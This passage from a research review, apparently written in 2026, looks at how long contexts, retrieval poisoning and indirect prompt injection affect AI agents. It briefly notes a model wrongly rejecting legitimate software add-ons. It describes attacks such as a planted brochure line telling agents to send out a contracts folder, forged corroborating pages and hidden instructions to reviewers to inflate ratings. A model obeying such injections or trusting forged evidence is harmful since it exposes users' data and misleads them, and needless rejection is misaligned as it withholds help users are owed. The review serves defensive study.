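4. It saves the 90-day period, and the software marks the old statement as superseded.
5. It updates the deadline and answers, citing only statements that are still active.

The agent still has to update the deadline itself, because the software doesn't automatically change conclusions that relied on a superseded statement.

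On the harder version of the OfficeQA Pro test, with 1,435 documents, GLM-5.3-Flash scored 61.1% with LongHarness, 42.2% with OpenAI's Codex and 35.6% with Anthropic's Claude Code. The LongHarness score fell to 51.1% when the store could only add statements, not revise them, and to 53.3% when free-form notes replaced the structured conclusions. Each figure comes from a single run of 90 questions, so a 10-point difference is only nine questions.

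The same experiment measured finding evidence separately from using it, although it relied on a language model to judge where failed runs went wrong. With Claude Code, the agent found the necessary evidence for 72.2% of questions. It carried that evidence into its final decision in 84.6% of those cases, and when it did, it got the exact answer 58.2% of the time. With LongHarness, the three rates were 87.8%, 87.3% and 79.7%. Better search explains part of the improvement, but the largest difference was in how often the agent got the exact answer after carrying the evidence into its final decision.

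*Beyond Memory* (2026) reports a similar benefit from keeping an explicit record of the current situation and unmet requirements. On LOCA-bench, success stayed broadly stable from 96,000 to 256,000 tokens, and at the longest length it was 11 to 16 points above the best alternative tested.

### When masking helps and when it hurts

Zhang and colleagues tested masking with open models of 4 to 284 billion parameters and several search tools. The software kept the latest five rounds of tool results and masked older ones, except for error messages. The agent could reopen any masked page. All rows in the table except the last are for BrowseComp-Plus, which uses a fixed collection of web pages.

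| Model and search tool | Accuracy without masking | With masking | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, keyword search | 28.9% | 35.5% | +6.6 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, AgentIR | 62.9% | 74.6% | +11.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, AgentIR | 79.4% | 79.5% | +0.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, AgentIR | 80.5% | 84.3% | +3.8 |
| Tongyi-DeepResearch, AgentIR | 80.7% | 79.6% | −1.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, live web (GAIA) | 72.8% | 68.0% | −4.8 |

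According to the paper, how much masking helps depends on both the quality of the search and the ability of the model. When the search is poor, the context contains little useful evidence, so masking helps only moderately. It helps most when a good search tool, such as AgentIR, finds the evidence but the model struggles to pick it out. A strong model already ignores most of the clutter, so masking is more likely to remove something it would have used.

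Tool results received most of their attention soon after they arrived and very little later. Agents also tended to reopen either the newest page or the very first one, and rarely those in between. Masking therefore mainly removes text that the agent has stopped using. If the agent does need that text, it has to search again, which takes more turns. For Qwen3.5-35B, masking corrected about three answers for every one it made wrong. For GPT-OSS-120B, the two numbers were about equal, so the average change was almost zero even though many individual answers changed.

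The pattern has exceptions. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gained more than GPT-OSS-120B despite a slightly higher starting score, and Qwen3.6-35B gained only 2.7 points with keyword search. The evidence that masking lowers overall accuracy is also weak. The GAIA scores are consistent with a set of about 100 questions, so the 4.8-point loss would be about five questions. The evidence that the benefit usually shrinks as the agent improves is much clearer. A system that doesn't let the agent reopen masked pages would probably do worse.

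### Whether length is the cause

The best evidence that length causes these failures is the decline of GPT-5.2 on LOCA-bench, the higher failure rate of longer searches, and the effect of shortening the context. None of these results isolates the effect of length, because larger environments also contained more items to process, longer searches probably involved harder questions, and agents with shortened contexts searched more.

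Some results are harder to reconcile with length as the main cause. GPT-4.1's accuracy varied by 43 points across AgentLongBench conditions of the same total length, and models in RECON did much better with a longer but more explicit record. In CompAct-Bench, the history to be summarised grew over time in both web searches and programming, but success fell in one and rose in the other.

Length itself probably hurts performance, since irrelevant text can dilute attention and shorten a model's reasoning. But in agent tasks, longer trajectories also accumulate more facts to combine, denser tool results, failed attempts and outdated conclusions, and these seem to cause much of the harm. Token count alone is therefore a poor predictor of failure.

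A cleaner experiment would make two longer copies of one unfinished search, one with neutral text added between the steps and the other with an equal number of tokens from failed searches. The agent would continue from each copy with the same question and evidence. If both copies lowered accuracy equally, length would be the better explanation.

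## False evidence among the retrieved documents

The forged amendment, which gives a notice period of 180 days, contains no instructions and directly answers the manager's question, so a good search should return it. An agent that rejected every claim in retrieved documents would not be fooled by the forgery, but it also couldn't help the manager.

The agent therefore can't recognise the forgery by its form and has to weigh the amendment against other evidence. A longer context changes how much other evidence there is and how likely the agent is to find it.

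### Where a false claim ends and an instruction begins

A simple test is to suppose that the passage is genuine. If the amendment were genuine, the agent would be right to rely on it and answer 180 days. But even if the supplier had written the line in the brochure, the agent still shouldn't send the folder anywhere, because the manager only asked for a notice period.

A tester could also add a fake "official notice" to the folder, with a false notice period of 180 days and a request that whoever handles the contract confirm it by email to an outside address. The 180-day figure is false evidence, and the request is an injected instruction. An agent could ignore the request and still answer 180 days, so the tester would have to score the answer and the email separately.

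A small change in wording can turn a claim about the contract into an order, as when "clause 12 no longer applies" becomes "ignore clause 12." Either wording could make the agent disregard the 90-day clause.

In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) hid text in a web page where software would read it but human visitors would not. The text was either an order to the agent to recommend a product or a supposed fact in the product's favour. On Gemini 3 Flash, the order worked in 1 of 44 cases and the supposed fact in 8. Across all 13 models, the average success rates were 0.3% and 2.4%. Most models resisted both almost every time, so the gap comes from a few models, but it fits the idea that safety training has mainly taught models to refuse orders.

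### How much false evidence it takes

In *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?*, Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had five agents use a search tool to judge whether 150 claims from a fact-checking dataset were true or false. Each search returned ten passages, and the researchers made one, three or five of them false. The drift rate is the share of verdicts that were wrong, excluding cases where the agent declined to give one.

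| Agent | No false passages | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 37.3% | 54.7% | 58.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.0% | 29.3% | 43.3% | 36.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 5.4% | 33.3% | 58.7% | 55.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.7% | 34.7% | 50.7% | 66.2% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 6.8% | 71.1% | 73.2% | 76.2% |
| Overall | 7.9% | 40.2% | 55.8% | 57.9% |

Adding a single false passage to nine ordinary search results caused most of the harm. Those nine may not all have addressed the claim, so the agents did not necessarily believe one source over nine that contradicted it. The overall rate leveled off after three false passages, but DeepSeek-V3 kept getting worse. When the test with five false passages out of ten was repeated on newer models, their average rate was 42.5%, compared with 58.4% for the original five models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate, at 26.3%.

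The first false document also had a larger effect than later ones on agents that write long research reports. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, tested two open-source research systems, each with three different models, on 100 tasks. They counted a failure only when the final report endorsed a specific false conclusion. No report did so without false documents. The average failure rate was 54.7% with one false document and between 58% and 61% with two to five.

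In the same study, Google's Gemini Deep Research behaved differently. It endorsed the false conclusion in 27% of reports with one false document and 54% with three, after which the rate levelled off. Chen and colleagues saw a similar rise on Gemini 3 Flash. The attack success rate was 39% with one source supporting the false claim, 55% with two different sources and 77% with three, but repeating a single source had almost no effect. The number of false documents can therefore matter, at least up to about three, though how much depends on the system.

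All these figures refer to documents the agent was likely to see. The share of false documents in the whole collection can be tiny, because an attacker writes them to match a particular question, so that share is a poor guide to how often an agent will read one. In *Knowledge Base Poisoning Attacks and Defense for Policy-Aware LLM-RAG Framework* (2026), a single false rule made up 1.6% of a knowledge base but was retrieved for about 85% of prompts. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026) reports that five documents aimed at one query, about 0.1% of a collection of scientific texts, cut a standard score for search quality from 0.465 to 0.183.

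### Style, authority and apparent agreement

Agents respond to signs of a source's reliability, but an attacker can fake many of them. Zhu and colleagues found that false documents attributed to prestigious institutions misled the open-source systems in 61.0% of reports, compared with 46.2% for obscure institutions. For Gemini Deep Research, the figures were 54% and 8%.

Both studies found informal text the least persuasive, but they disagree about which style is the most persuasive. Zhan and colleagues found the highest drift rate for neutral news prose (54.8%), followed by formal academic prose (42.4%) and rumour (36.9%). In the study by Zhu and colleagues, false research papers were the most persuasive (61.0%), followed by blogs (53.0%), news articles (44.0%) and social media posts (37.5%). The tasks may explain the difference, since a research report normally relies on papers and a fact-check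 often relies on news.

Zhan and colleagues also report that agents wrongly rejected 14.5% of true claims when the wording was cautious ("results suggest") and 6.8% when it was confident. But judging from the percentages, each model was tested on only about 15 claims in each condition, so the overall difference is about five errors.

Agreement between sources is a stronger signal than style, and it has already misled chatbots outside the laboratory. In March 2026, a televised consumer investigation invented a fitness tracker called Apollo-9 and spread fake reviews of it online. Several chatbots then listed it among their top recommendations. Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*, describe the incident and built a controlled version of it. They added 770 false pages promoting invented brands to about 72,000 real web pages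 on consumer products. The number of false pages and the underlying claims stayed the same, but the pages came in three versions:

- a bare promotional claim
- the same claim inside a plausible guide, ranking or review
- the same claim with apparent support from ratings, certificates, reports and other pages

Ten agents answered 120 shopping questions by searching the collection and opening pages. The "fooled rate" is the share of runs exposed to an invented brand in which the final answer recommended that brand, even weakly. The last column shows results with an added prompt that warned agents about unfamiliar brands and fake corroboration.

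| Model | Bare claim | Plausible context | Apparent support | Apparent support, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 29.7% | 38.6% | 51.6% | 33.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% | 47.6% | 46.8% | 42.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 37.5% | 32.3% | 35.9% | 18.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 26.6% | 45.2% | 31.7% | 23.4% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 59.4% | 63.8% | 65.1% | 46.8% |
| Average of all ten | 43.4% | 48.0% | 51.0% | 38.8% |

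Apparent support raised the average by under 8 points, and Kimi K3 did not get worse. The percentages are consistent with about 64 exposed runs in each cell, so a 10-point difference for one model is about six runs. Apparent support had a clearer effect on how well the agents identified the unreliable evidence. A language model graded this from 0 to 2, and the average grade fell from 1.02 for bare claims to 0.33 for apparently supported ones.

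Chen and colleagues found that agreement between pages had a larger effect in a test of 44 questions on health, finance, law and consumer technology. The average success rate across the 13 models was 14.2% for one page with forged authority, 24.8% for three pages that independently agreed, and 37.2% for three pages that cited one another. Overall success rates ranged from 0.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash.

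A score of zero does not mean that a family of models is immune. In the other study, which also counted lukewarm recommendations and left out unexposed runs, Claude Opus 4.8 recommended invented brands in up to half of the runs counted. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was also too cautious in a small extra test. When asked to recommend add-ons for the real agent software OpenClaw, with no attack present, it wrongly rejected OpenClaw or its add-ons in 8 of 10 cases. GPT-5.4-mini made no such mistake, but under attack it accepted an invented add-on in all 10 cases.

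Models often treat pages that cite one another, or copy the same press release, as independent sources. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) found that models normally trusted government sources more than social media, but every model tested favored the social media claim when two social media sources contradicted one government source. Repetition also outweighed credibility, unlike in the test on Gemini 3 Flash. Asking models to assess their sources reduced the effect of repetition more than the effect of a real majority.

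Telling a model where the copies came from can help, but it doesn't necessarily make the model better at judging them. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026), models judged claims repeated in identical news reports. When told in a note that the reports had a single source, Gemini Pro accepted none of the false claims about invented people. It treated true claims about invented people almost the same way, so the note made it more cautious but no better at telling true from false. The manager's agent would need to recognize that three letters quoting the forged amendment are not additional evidence, while an independent record of the 90-day period is.

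### Why checking often fails to correct the answer

Accurate documents can counter a false one only if the agent reads them and revises its answer. *Synthetic Web* (Shah and Ozgur, 2026) built four artificial webs with 15,476 articles in total, in which several articles supported each true claim. When one false article was placed at the top of the first search results, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%, and o3's from 48.4% to 16.7%. Enough evidence was available, but the models seldom looked for more when sources disagreed. GPT-5 made almost the same number of tool calls with the false article (6.61) as without it (6.45), although it could have made many more. In a small sample, people using the same search tool scored 98% without the false article and 93% with it.

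The false article's position may not explain much of this. Shah and Ozgur tested only the top position. Chen et al. and Zhu et al. moved false documents up and down the results and found little difference.

Bi and colleagues used a stricter measure of checking, counting it only when an agent searched for independent evidence about the invented brand and then opened a new, honest page. Agents did this in about 2% of exposed runs with the ordinary prompt and 17% with the warning. With the warning, the rate of checking was the same for all three versions of the false pages, but the fooled rate rose from 28.6% for bare claims to 38.6% for apparently supported ones. In the few runs where a warned agent accepted the brand and then checked it, the agent corrected itself in 9 of 11 cases with bare claims and 2 of 3 with apparent support. These are far too few cases to show that apparent support makes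 correction harder.

Bi and colleagues tested two models with and without explicit reasoning. With the ordinary prompt, reasoning lowered the fooled rate from 47.8% to 38.1% for Kimi K3 and from 50.3% to 34.2% for Qwen3.8-27B.

Telling agents to check their sources also has drawbacks. The warning raised token use by an average of 24.5% and made answers slightly less useful. In a small test by Zhan and colleagues, a prompt to scrutinise search results cut attack success from 41% to 14%, but also cut the completion of ordinary tasks from 83% to 54%. Filtering out suspicious passages before the agent reads them has similar risks, which the section on defences covers.

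### What a longer context could change

Depending on what the added text contains, a longer context could help by providing more genuine evidence, or do harm if the agent overlooks the passage that would correct the false one. In a simplified example that excludes the outdated 60-day clause, the current clause and the forged amendment are each 80 tokens long.

| Folder | Total tokens | Sources for 90 days | Sources for 180 days | Forged text as a share of all tokens | Forged share of sources on the question |
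|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8,000 | 1 | 1 | 1% | 50% |
| Invoices added | 128,000 | 1 | 1 | 0.06% | 50% |
| Letters confirming 90 days added | 128,000 | 9 | 1 | 0.06% | 10% |
| Two more forgeries and invoices added | 128,000 | 1 | 3 | 0.19% | 75% |

Only accurate documents that contradict the false evidence can outweigh it. Adding irrelevant documents makes the false text a much smaller share of the context but leaves it uncontradicted. "Contamination share" is therefore ambiguous unless a study states whether it is a share of all the text in the context or only of the documents that address the question.

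The risk of missing the correction can be written as a formula. Let *t* be the chance that the agent finds the true clause, *f* the chance that it finds the forgery, and *c* the chance that it chooses the truth when it finds both. If the two searches succeed or fail independently:

correct = *t* × [(1 − *f*) + *f* × *c*]

misled = *f* × [(1 − *t*) + *t* × (1 − *c*)]

The table uses invented values to show how different the results could be.

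| Situation | *t* | *f* | *c* | Correct | Misled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short folder | 95% | 95% | 60% | 59% | 41% |
| Long folder, both passages harder to find | 70% | 70% | 60% | 50% | 41% |
| Long folder, only the true clause harder to find | 70% | 95% | 60% | 43% | 55% |
| Long folder with confirming letters | 95% | 95% | 80% | 77% | 23% |

In the second row, the agent has become less accurate, but the attack success rate hasn't changed. The third row is the most worrying, and a capable forger could cause it by matching the wording of likely questions while the real clause uses legal language. Length could also lower *c*, because long padding made reasoning models check their work less in the experiments with Shakespeare's plays, and explicit reasoning helped agents resist invented brands.

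Some evidence suggests that accurate material can weaken the effect of a false claim. In the study by Zhu and colleagues, agents endorsed the false conclusion in 40.5% of reports when they saw it before starting their research, 44.2% when they saw it midway, and 85.5% when they saw it just before writing. Agents that saw it early had time to find contrary evidence. But the late documents were also what the agents had read most recently, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of contrary evidence from that of recency.

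Adding clean passages to a short retrieval list has had mixed results. *DenialRAG* (2026) found that they did little to reduce the effect of one false passage in two small models. *PIDP-Attack* (2026), which combines false content with injected instructions, reports that the attack's success can rise and fall as the list grows. In *ToxicRAG* (2026), the effect varied by attack. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) kept the number of false documents at five while increasing the list from 5 documents to 10 and 20. According to the paper, the added clean documents should weaken the attack, but the experiment measured how well a detector worked, not whether the answers improved.

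### What the tests have varied

No published study appears to vary the number of false documents and the total length independently in long, realistic inputs. Existing tests cover parts of that question.

| Study | False evidence | Length of the input |
|---|---|---|
| Zhan and colleagues | 1, 3 or 5 of 10 passages | Ten passages throughout |
| Chen and colleagues | 1 to 3 of up to 10 results | Not varied separately |
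| Zhu and colleagues | 0 to 5 documents | Depends on the agent's research |
| Bi and colleagues | Same number of pages, more or less persuasive | Depends on the agent's searches |
| *DenialRAG* | 1 passage | Grows as clean passages are added |
| *Copies Are Not Confirmations* | 1 to 10 copies of a report | Grows with the copies, plus one control |

The control in the last row nearly separates the effect of prompt length from that of the number of copies. It mixes three copies with seven unrelated reports, so the prompt is as long as the one with ten copies. But ten news reports are still a short input, and the control tests only one number of copies.

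*The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) includes a test with much longer inputs, from 10,000 to a million characters. Each input contains exactly one statement that contradicts the model's general knowledge rather than another document.

Other studies change the length of the false passage itself. In *Shallow Robustness, Deep Vulnerabilities* (2025), longer misleading passages lowered the accuracy of GPT-4.1 and MedGemma 27B further on medical questions, while the effect on Claude Sonnet 4 levelled off. *Exploring the Impact of Instruction-Tuning on LLM's Susceptibility to Misinformation* (2025) found no consistent effect of length. These results don't measure the effect of a short false passage in a long set of retrieved documents.

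The closest test of the effect of false evidence is another version of the secret-code task that Liu gave to small models. In this version, some of the surrounding statements gave a different code for the same item. In inputs of up to 2,048 tokens, accuracy was at least 97% without a conflicting statement and between 25% and 52% with at least one. At a fixed length of 2,048 tokens, Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy fell further as the number of conflicting statements increased.

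The number of rival statements, however, grew with input length, from an average of about 3 at 2,048 tokens to about 50 at 32,768, and every input of 4,096 tokens or more had at least one. The rival statements had the same format as the true one, with no date, author or other clue to which was correct. A purchasing agent could compare signatures, dates and correspondence, so Liu's test measures competition between statements more than the ability to judge them.

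## Injected instructions in long documents

The line in the product brochure tells AI readers to send the contracts folder to an outside address. It is about 40 tokens long whether the folder contains 8,000 tokens or 128,000. The manager's question is just as short, so adding more invoices could cause the model to overlook either one. The experiments in this section used models without added defences such as filters or special training, which are covered in a separate section.

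### Two opposite predictions

A model can miss the notice clause in a long input. If it misses the injected line in the brochure the same way, the attack success rate (ASR) should fall as the input grows.

Applications often put the user's instruction before the documents, so each added page moves the instruction further from the point where the model starts its answer. If length weakens the instruction's effect, the attack success rate (ASR) should rise as documents get longer, and the agent should complete the user's task less often.

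In the one-head case from the section on finding a passage, both things happen at once. Suppose the manager's question has 20 tokens that score 6 points above padding, and the injection has 40 tokens that score 5 points above it. In an input of 4,000 tokens, the question receives 45% of the attention and the injection 33%. At 128,000 tokens, the shares are 5.7% and 4.2%. The question gets about 1.4 times as much attention as the injection in both cases, because the number of tokens in the input cancels out:

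question's share ÷ injection's share = (*k*₁ × e^*d*₁) ÷ (*k*₂ × e^*d*₂)

Here *k*₁ and *d*₁ are the length and advantage of the question, and *k*₂ and *d*₂ are those of the injection. On this simplified account, padding helps neither the attacker nor the user. Real models could favour one side, for example if a token's position changes its score or if training makes the model keep attending to the first instruction in the context.

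### Attacks on four document tasks

Liu and colleagues built LongPIBench, released in August 2026, because most earlier tests of prompt injection used inputs of only tens to a few hundred tokens. Its documents range from thousands to tens of thousands of tokens. Each of the four tasks has 100 synthetic documents and a set of real ones. GPT-5 wrote the synthetic papers section by section, and each prompt included a summary of the earlier sections to keep the text consistent.

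| Task | What the user asks for | What counts as a successful attack |
|---|---|---|
| Paper review | Strengths, weaknesses and a rating from 1 to 9 | A rating of 8 or 9 |
| Résumé screening | A summary and a decision on whether the candidate qualifies | The candidate qualifies |
| Code review | Comments and a decision on whether to approve the change | Approval |
| Email summary | A summary of the thread and a draft reply | The summary includes the attacker's link |

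In all four tasks, the attacker tries to change something the user asked for. None of the attacks requires the agent to use a tool, unlike the brochure line, which works only if the agent sends the folder.

The study uses six handwritten attacks. The simplest contains only the demand. Three others add formatting characters, a false signal that the task is finished, or a request to disregard earlier instructions, and a fifth combines these techniques. The sixth is written as if by someone with authority, such as the conference organisers or a senior engineer, and includes reasons for the result it demands. Two further attacks use automated search to find effective wording, which requires access to the model's internals. The paper-review attacks imitate the hidden requests to AI reviewers that Nikkei found in real papers, a practice that *Nature* has also reported.

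The table gives success rates averaged over the four tasks. The paper reports only the authority attack for the two newest models.

| Model | No attack | Plain demand | Combined tricks | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6% | 64% | 65% | 89% |
| GPT-4o | 9% | 22% | 28% | 79% |
| GPT-4.1 | 8% | 27% | 33% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 | 8% | – | – | 61% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 10% | – | – | 98% |

Plain demands usually failed on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but messages that claimed authority usually worked. For email summaries, the plain demand almost never worked on either model, while the authority attack succeeded in 69% and 68% of cases. This fits the previous section's result on search agents, where a supposed fact worked more often than an order. But the authority attack combines a supposed fact with an order, so a high rating could come from the false evidence, such as the awards it claims for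 the paper, as much as from the order.

Synthetic documents may overstate the danger in some tasks. The authority attack succeeded on every real paper, email thread and code change, but on only 42% of real résumés. On synthetic résumés, its success rate was between 95% and 100% for all six open models in the main test.

### The same attack in shorter and longer texts

Attacks that often succeed on long documents might work just as well on short ones, so high success rates don't show that length is to blame. Liu and colleagues tested this for paper review by giving the model the abstract alone, the abstract with two randomly chosen sections, or the full paper, while keeping the attack the same. Without any defence, the attack success rate (ASR) was already 92% with the abstract alone and 93% with the two added sections.

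The study reports 98% for the full paper, but that whole row of results is identical to the averages over all four tasks. The separate result for paper review is 100%. With 100 papers, a rise from 92% to 98% could easily be chance, but a rise to 100% probably isn't.

Even the larger rise could be due entirely to the position of the injection. When the researchers put the injection in the introduction of a full paper, the ASR was 92%, the same as with the abstract alone. It reached 100% when they put it in the methodology or the conclusion. The attack also almost always worked on the shortest input, which left little room for the ASR to rise with length. With two of the six defences in the same test, the ASR rose far more.

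*MINE* (Phan, Pham and Nguyen, 2026) makes a better comparison, pairing each of 694 questions with a short and a long text. The short texts come from an existing set of encyclopedia passages with injected instructions. Tests of this type typically use texts of 100 to 300 words. For the long texts, the researchers had GPT-5.4-mini find the sentence that answers the question and write 1,500 to 2,000 words on the same topic before it and again after it, without mentioning the answer. The long texts average 4,032 words, or roughly 5,400 tokens.

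The table gives averages over the five kinds of attack tested, without defences. Four resemble those in LongPIBench, and the fifth changes the subject gradually, as in a conversation.

| Model | ASR, short | ASR, long | Correct answers, short | Correct answers, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 87.2% | 87.4% | 23.1% | 9.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70.5% | 75.5% | 39.4% | 29.9% |
| Qwen3 30B | 76.5% | 73.5% | 28.8% | 30.7% |

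Making the text many times longer barely changed the attack success rate (ASR), which rose by 5 points on Llama 3.1 70B, fell by 3 on another model and stayed the same on a third. More than half of the increase on Llama came from attacks that use formatting characters, whose ASR rose from 43.4% to 58.4%.

Some of these averages had little room to rise because they include attacks that nearly always worked. The plain demand is more informative because it succeeded less often. As length increased, its ASR went from 37.2% to 38.5% on Llama 3.1 70B, from 79.4% to 78.7% on Llama 3.2 3B, and from 57.6% to 51.0% on Qwen3 30B. These results show no sign that length makes a plain injection more effective, and some sign that it makes one less effective on Qwen3 30B.

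Length reduced accuracy on the user's question more than it changed obedience to the injection. When Llama 3.2 3B read a short text containing a plain demand, it answered 44.8% of questions correctly and obeyed the injection in 79.4% of cases, so it did both in at least 24% of cases. With the long text, it obeyed just as often but answered only 19.2% of questions correctly. Length may therefore weaken the user's instruction without strengthening the attacker's, which would make the second prediction half right. But the answer was also harder to find in the longer text, which could explain some of the lost accuracy.

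One attack did succeed clearly more often on long texts when no defence was used. Phan and colleagues wrote it to get past their own defence, using text on the same subject as the document. On Llama 3.1 70B, its ASR rose from 90.2% on short texts to 98.9% on long ones, and correct answers fell from 13.7% to 2.9%. An injection that blends in with its surroundings may benefit more from length than one that plainly doesn't belong, though a single attack on a single model can't establish this.

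*Divide and Inject* (Lee, Wei and colleagues, September 2026) reported that average attack success on agents rose from 54.1% with 2,000 tokens of filler to a peak of 61.4% with 8,000, then levelled off at 60.8% with 16,000.

The longest texts in these tests are far shorter than a folder with hundreds of thousands of tokens. Within the lengths tested, neither prediction fits the results well. Undefended models that follow an injection in a short text usually follow it in a longer one too.

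### Start, middle or end of a text

Position matters more than length in some tasks. Liu and colleagues placed the same injection at the front, middle and end of their documents. In papers, these positions were the introduction, methodology and conclusion. In code changes, they were the first line, a middle line and the last line.

In *Where You Inject Matters*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on agents that worked through several files, messages or web pages per task. They used the same injected text everywhere and counted only the runs in which the agent had read it.

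| Task | Model | Start | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper review | Llama 3.1 8B | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| Résumé screening | Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Email summary | Llama 3.1 8B | 62% | 71% | 70% |
| Code review | Llama 3.1 8B | 53% | 85% | 87% |
| Agent, coding | GPT-5.4 | 12.6% | 11.1% | 13.0% |
| Agent, office workflow | GPT-5.4 | 2.3% | 3.3% | 5.7% |
| Agent, various tools | GPT-4o | 39.5% | 40.1% | 51.2% |

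Instructions injected at the end were at least as effective as those at the start in every row, but the difference was large only for code review and for the agent with various tools. Guo and colleagues suggest that text near the end has more influence because the agent reads it just before acting.

That explanation fits their tool-use result better than their code-review result. If recency were the main cause, an injection in the middle of a code change should work less well than one at the end, but the two were almost equally effective. Only injections on the first line were less effective. Liu and colleagues suggest that instructions at the beginning of the input are less likely to override an injection that comes later. A simpler reason may be that models that review code have learned to pay little attention to the first line of a file, which often holds a licence or a short description.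 Guo and colleagues found almost no effect of position in coding, which is another reason not to treat the 34-point gap as a general rule.

The results also differ from the older finding that models overlook the middle of their input. An injection in the middle was always at least nearly as effective as one at the start, and sometimes far more effective.

### Which document carries the injection

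An agent may obey an instruction in one file and ignore the same instruction in another. Guo and colleagues call this the "trust region effect". They studied it with 30 long tasks and 24 attacker goals. They could place the injected instruction in 36 kinds of content, including source code, calendar entries and restaurant reviews. Scripts checked whether each attack achieved its goal.

With GPT-5.4, an injection in a documentation file (a README or a to-do list) succeeded 2.6 times as often on average as the same text in a code or data file. Nearly all of the difference comes from two of the seven coding goals, which were to list all the project's files and to add a database query with a well-known security flaw. Injections with these goals succeeded 59% to 86% of the time in documentation and 11% to 30% of the time in code and data files. The other five goals rarely succeeded in any type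 of file, and one of them, a request for discriminatory code, succeeded more often in code files (10%) than in either kind of documentation (0% and 4%).

The user's prompt may have contributed. Every coding task began with a request to look through the project, including any setup files or documentation, before starting work. An agent could reasonably take this to mean that the README contained instructions it should follow.

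The most effective place to inject an instruction varied between agents. GPT-4o was most vulnerable to instructions in web pages, local files and reviews, while Gemini 3.1 Pro was more vulnerable to those in shared documents and calendar entries. In the contracts folder, the brochure line might be more dangerous in a cover note that explains how the folder is organised than in an invoice, but a tester would have to check this for each model.

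Guo and colleagues also checked whether length explained their results. Across 15 files from the coding projects, longer files had a slightly lower attack success rate, with a rank correlation of −0.34. This could easily be chance (p = 0.22), since with 15 files only a correlation stronger than about 0.5 would be significant. The files also differed in type. The result weakly favours the idea that length hides an injection, but it can't rule out a moderate effect in either direction.

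Longer tasks had a clearer effect. The ASR was 23.8% when the user requested a single coding job, 12.2% with two or three jobs, and 10.7% with four or five. These rates count only runs in which the agent had read the injection, so unread files don't explain the decline. An agent with several jobs to finish may be less likely to take on another. But longer tasks also fill the context with more text, and the groups contained different jobs, so we can't tell from this comparison which of these factors mattered.

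In the tasks with various tools, GPT-4o ignored the injected instruction in 81.3% of failed attacks, openly refused it in 0.7%, and tried but failed to carry it out in the remaining 18%. GPT-5.4 ignored it in 66.8% and refused it in 33.2%. A model would carry on without comment if it missed the injection among the other text, but also if it had learned to treat tool results as data, so these figures can't confirm that any injection went unnoticed.

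### Late in a document, early in a task

An agent reads documents one after another, so an injection has a position in the agent's trajectory as well as in the document. In *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, Rashidi (2026) tested the effect of trajectory position with 20 short office tasks, such as looking up meetings or summarising a financial report. Each task was designed to use three tools in a fixed order. Rashidi added the injection to the result of the first, second, third, fourth or fifth tool call and ran GPT-4o-mini once on each combination of task and position.

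| Tool result with the injection | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR, all runs | 60% | 20% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Successes among runs that read the injection | 12 of 18 | 4 of 7 | 2 of 7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 1 |

Much of the decline in the first row comes from runs that ended before the agent reached the injection. The second row excludes those runs, and the success rate still falls, from 67% at the first tool call to 57% and then 29%. Rashidi suggests that two harmless results give the agent a clear sense of its task, which makes an unrelated instruction easier to dismiss.

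With so few runs, the difference between 12 of 18 and 2 of 7 could be chance, although the downward trend across all five positions is harder to attribute to chance. The runs that reached the third tool also came from a different mix of tasks than those that stopped after the first, and an agent might be harder to distract in those tasks wherever the injection appears. Claude Haiku 4.5 had an ASR of zero at every position, but in 9 of its 20 runs with the injection in the first tool result, it called no tools and so never encountered the injection.

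To avoid comparing different tasks, Guo and colleagues used one office task with four sources of information. They reworded the request so that GPT-5.4 would read the sources in each of the 24 possible orders, for a total of 1,440 runs. The ASR was 6.8% when the agent read the injected source first, and 3.5%, 5.4% and 4.9% when it read that source second, third and fourth. The first position had the highest rate, as in Rashidi's study, but the differences could be due to chance. With rates this low, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

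An injection works better late in a document but early in a task. These findings are compatible because the two kinds of position measure different things. A model reads a whole document before it writes anything, so text at the end is closest to the start of its output. An agent responds after every tool result, so an injection in the newest file is always recent, whether the agent has opened one file or fifteen. An injection later in the task differs in that the agent has already done more of the user's work when it reads it.

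If both effects are real, the brochure line would be most likely to succeed at the end of the first file the agent opens. The evidence for this combination is limited. The 1,440 runs covered every pairing of reading order and position within the text, so each pairing had only 120 runs and, at an ASR of about 5%, around six successful attacks.

The two effects also suggest that length matters differently in a single document than in a trajectory. A longer document gives an attacker more places to put an injection, but its last page is no further from the answer. A long trajectory may give some protection, because the agent is often well into its task when it reads the injection. A study that reports only total tokens would not distinguish the two cases.

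### Scores for frontier models

The best recent models resist most injected instructions. In tests by Guo and colleagues, the attack success rate (ASR) in each of the three task types was at most 0.6% for GPT-5.6 and at most 2.6% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Gemini 3.1 Pro, also a strong model, followed the injected instructions in 67.0% of coding runs and 65.3% of office runs.

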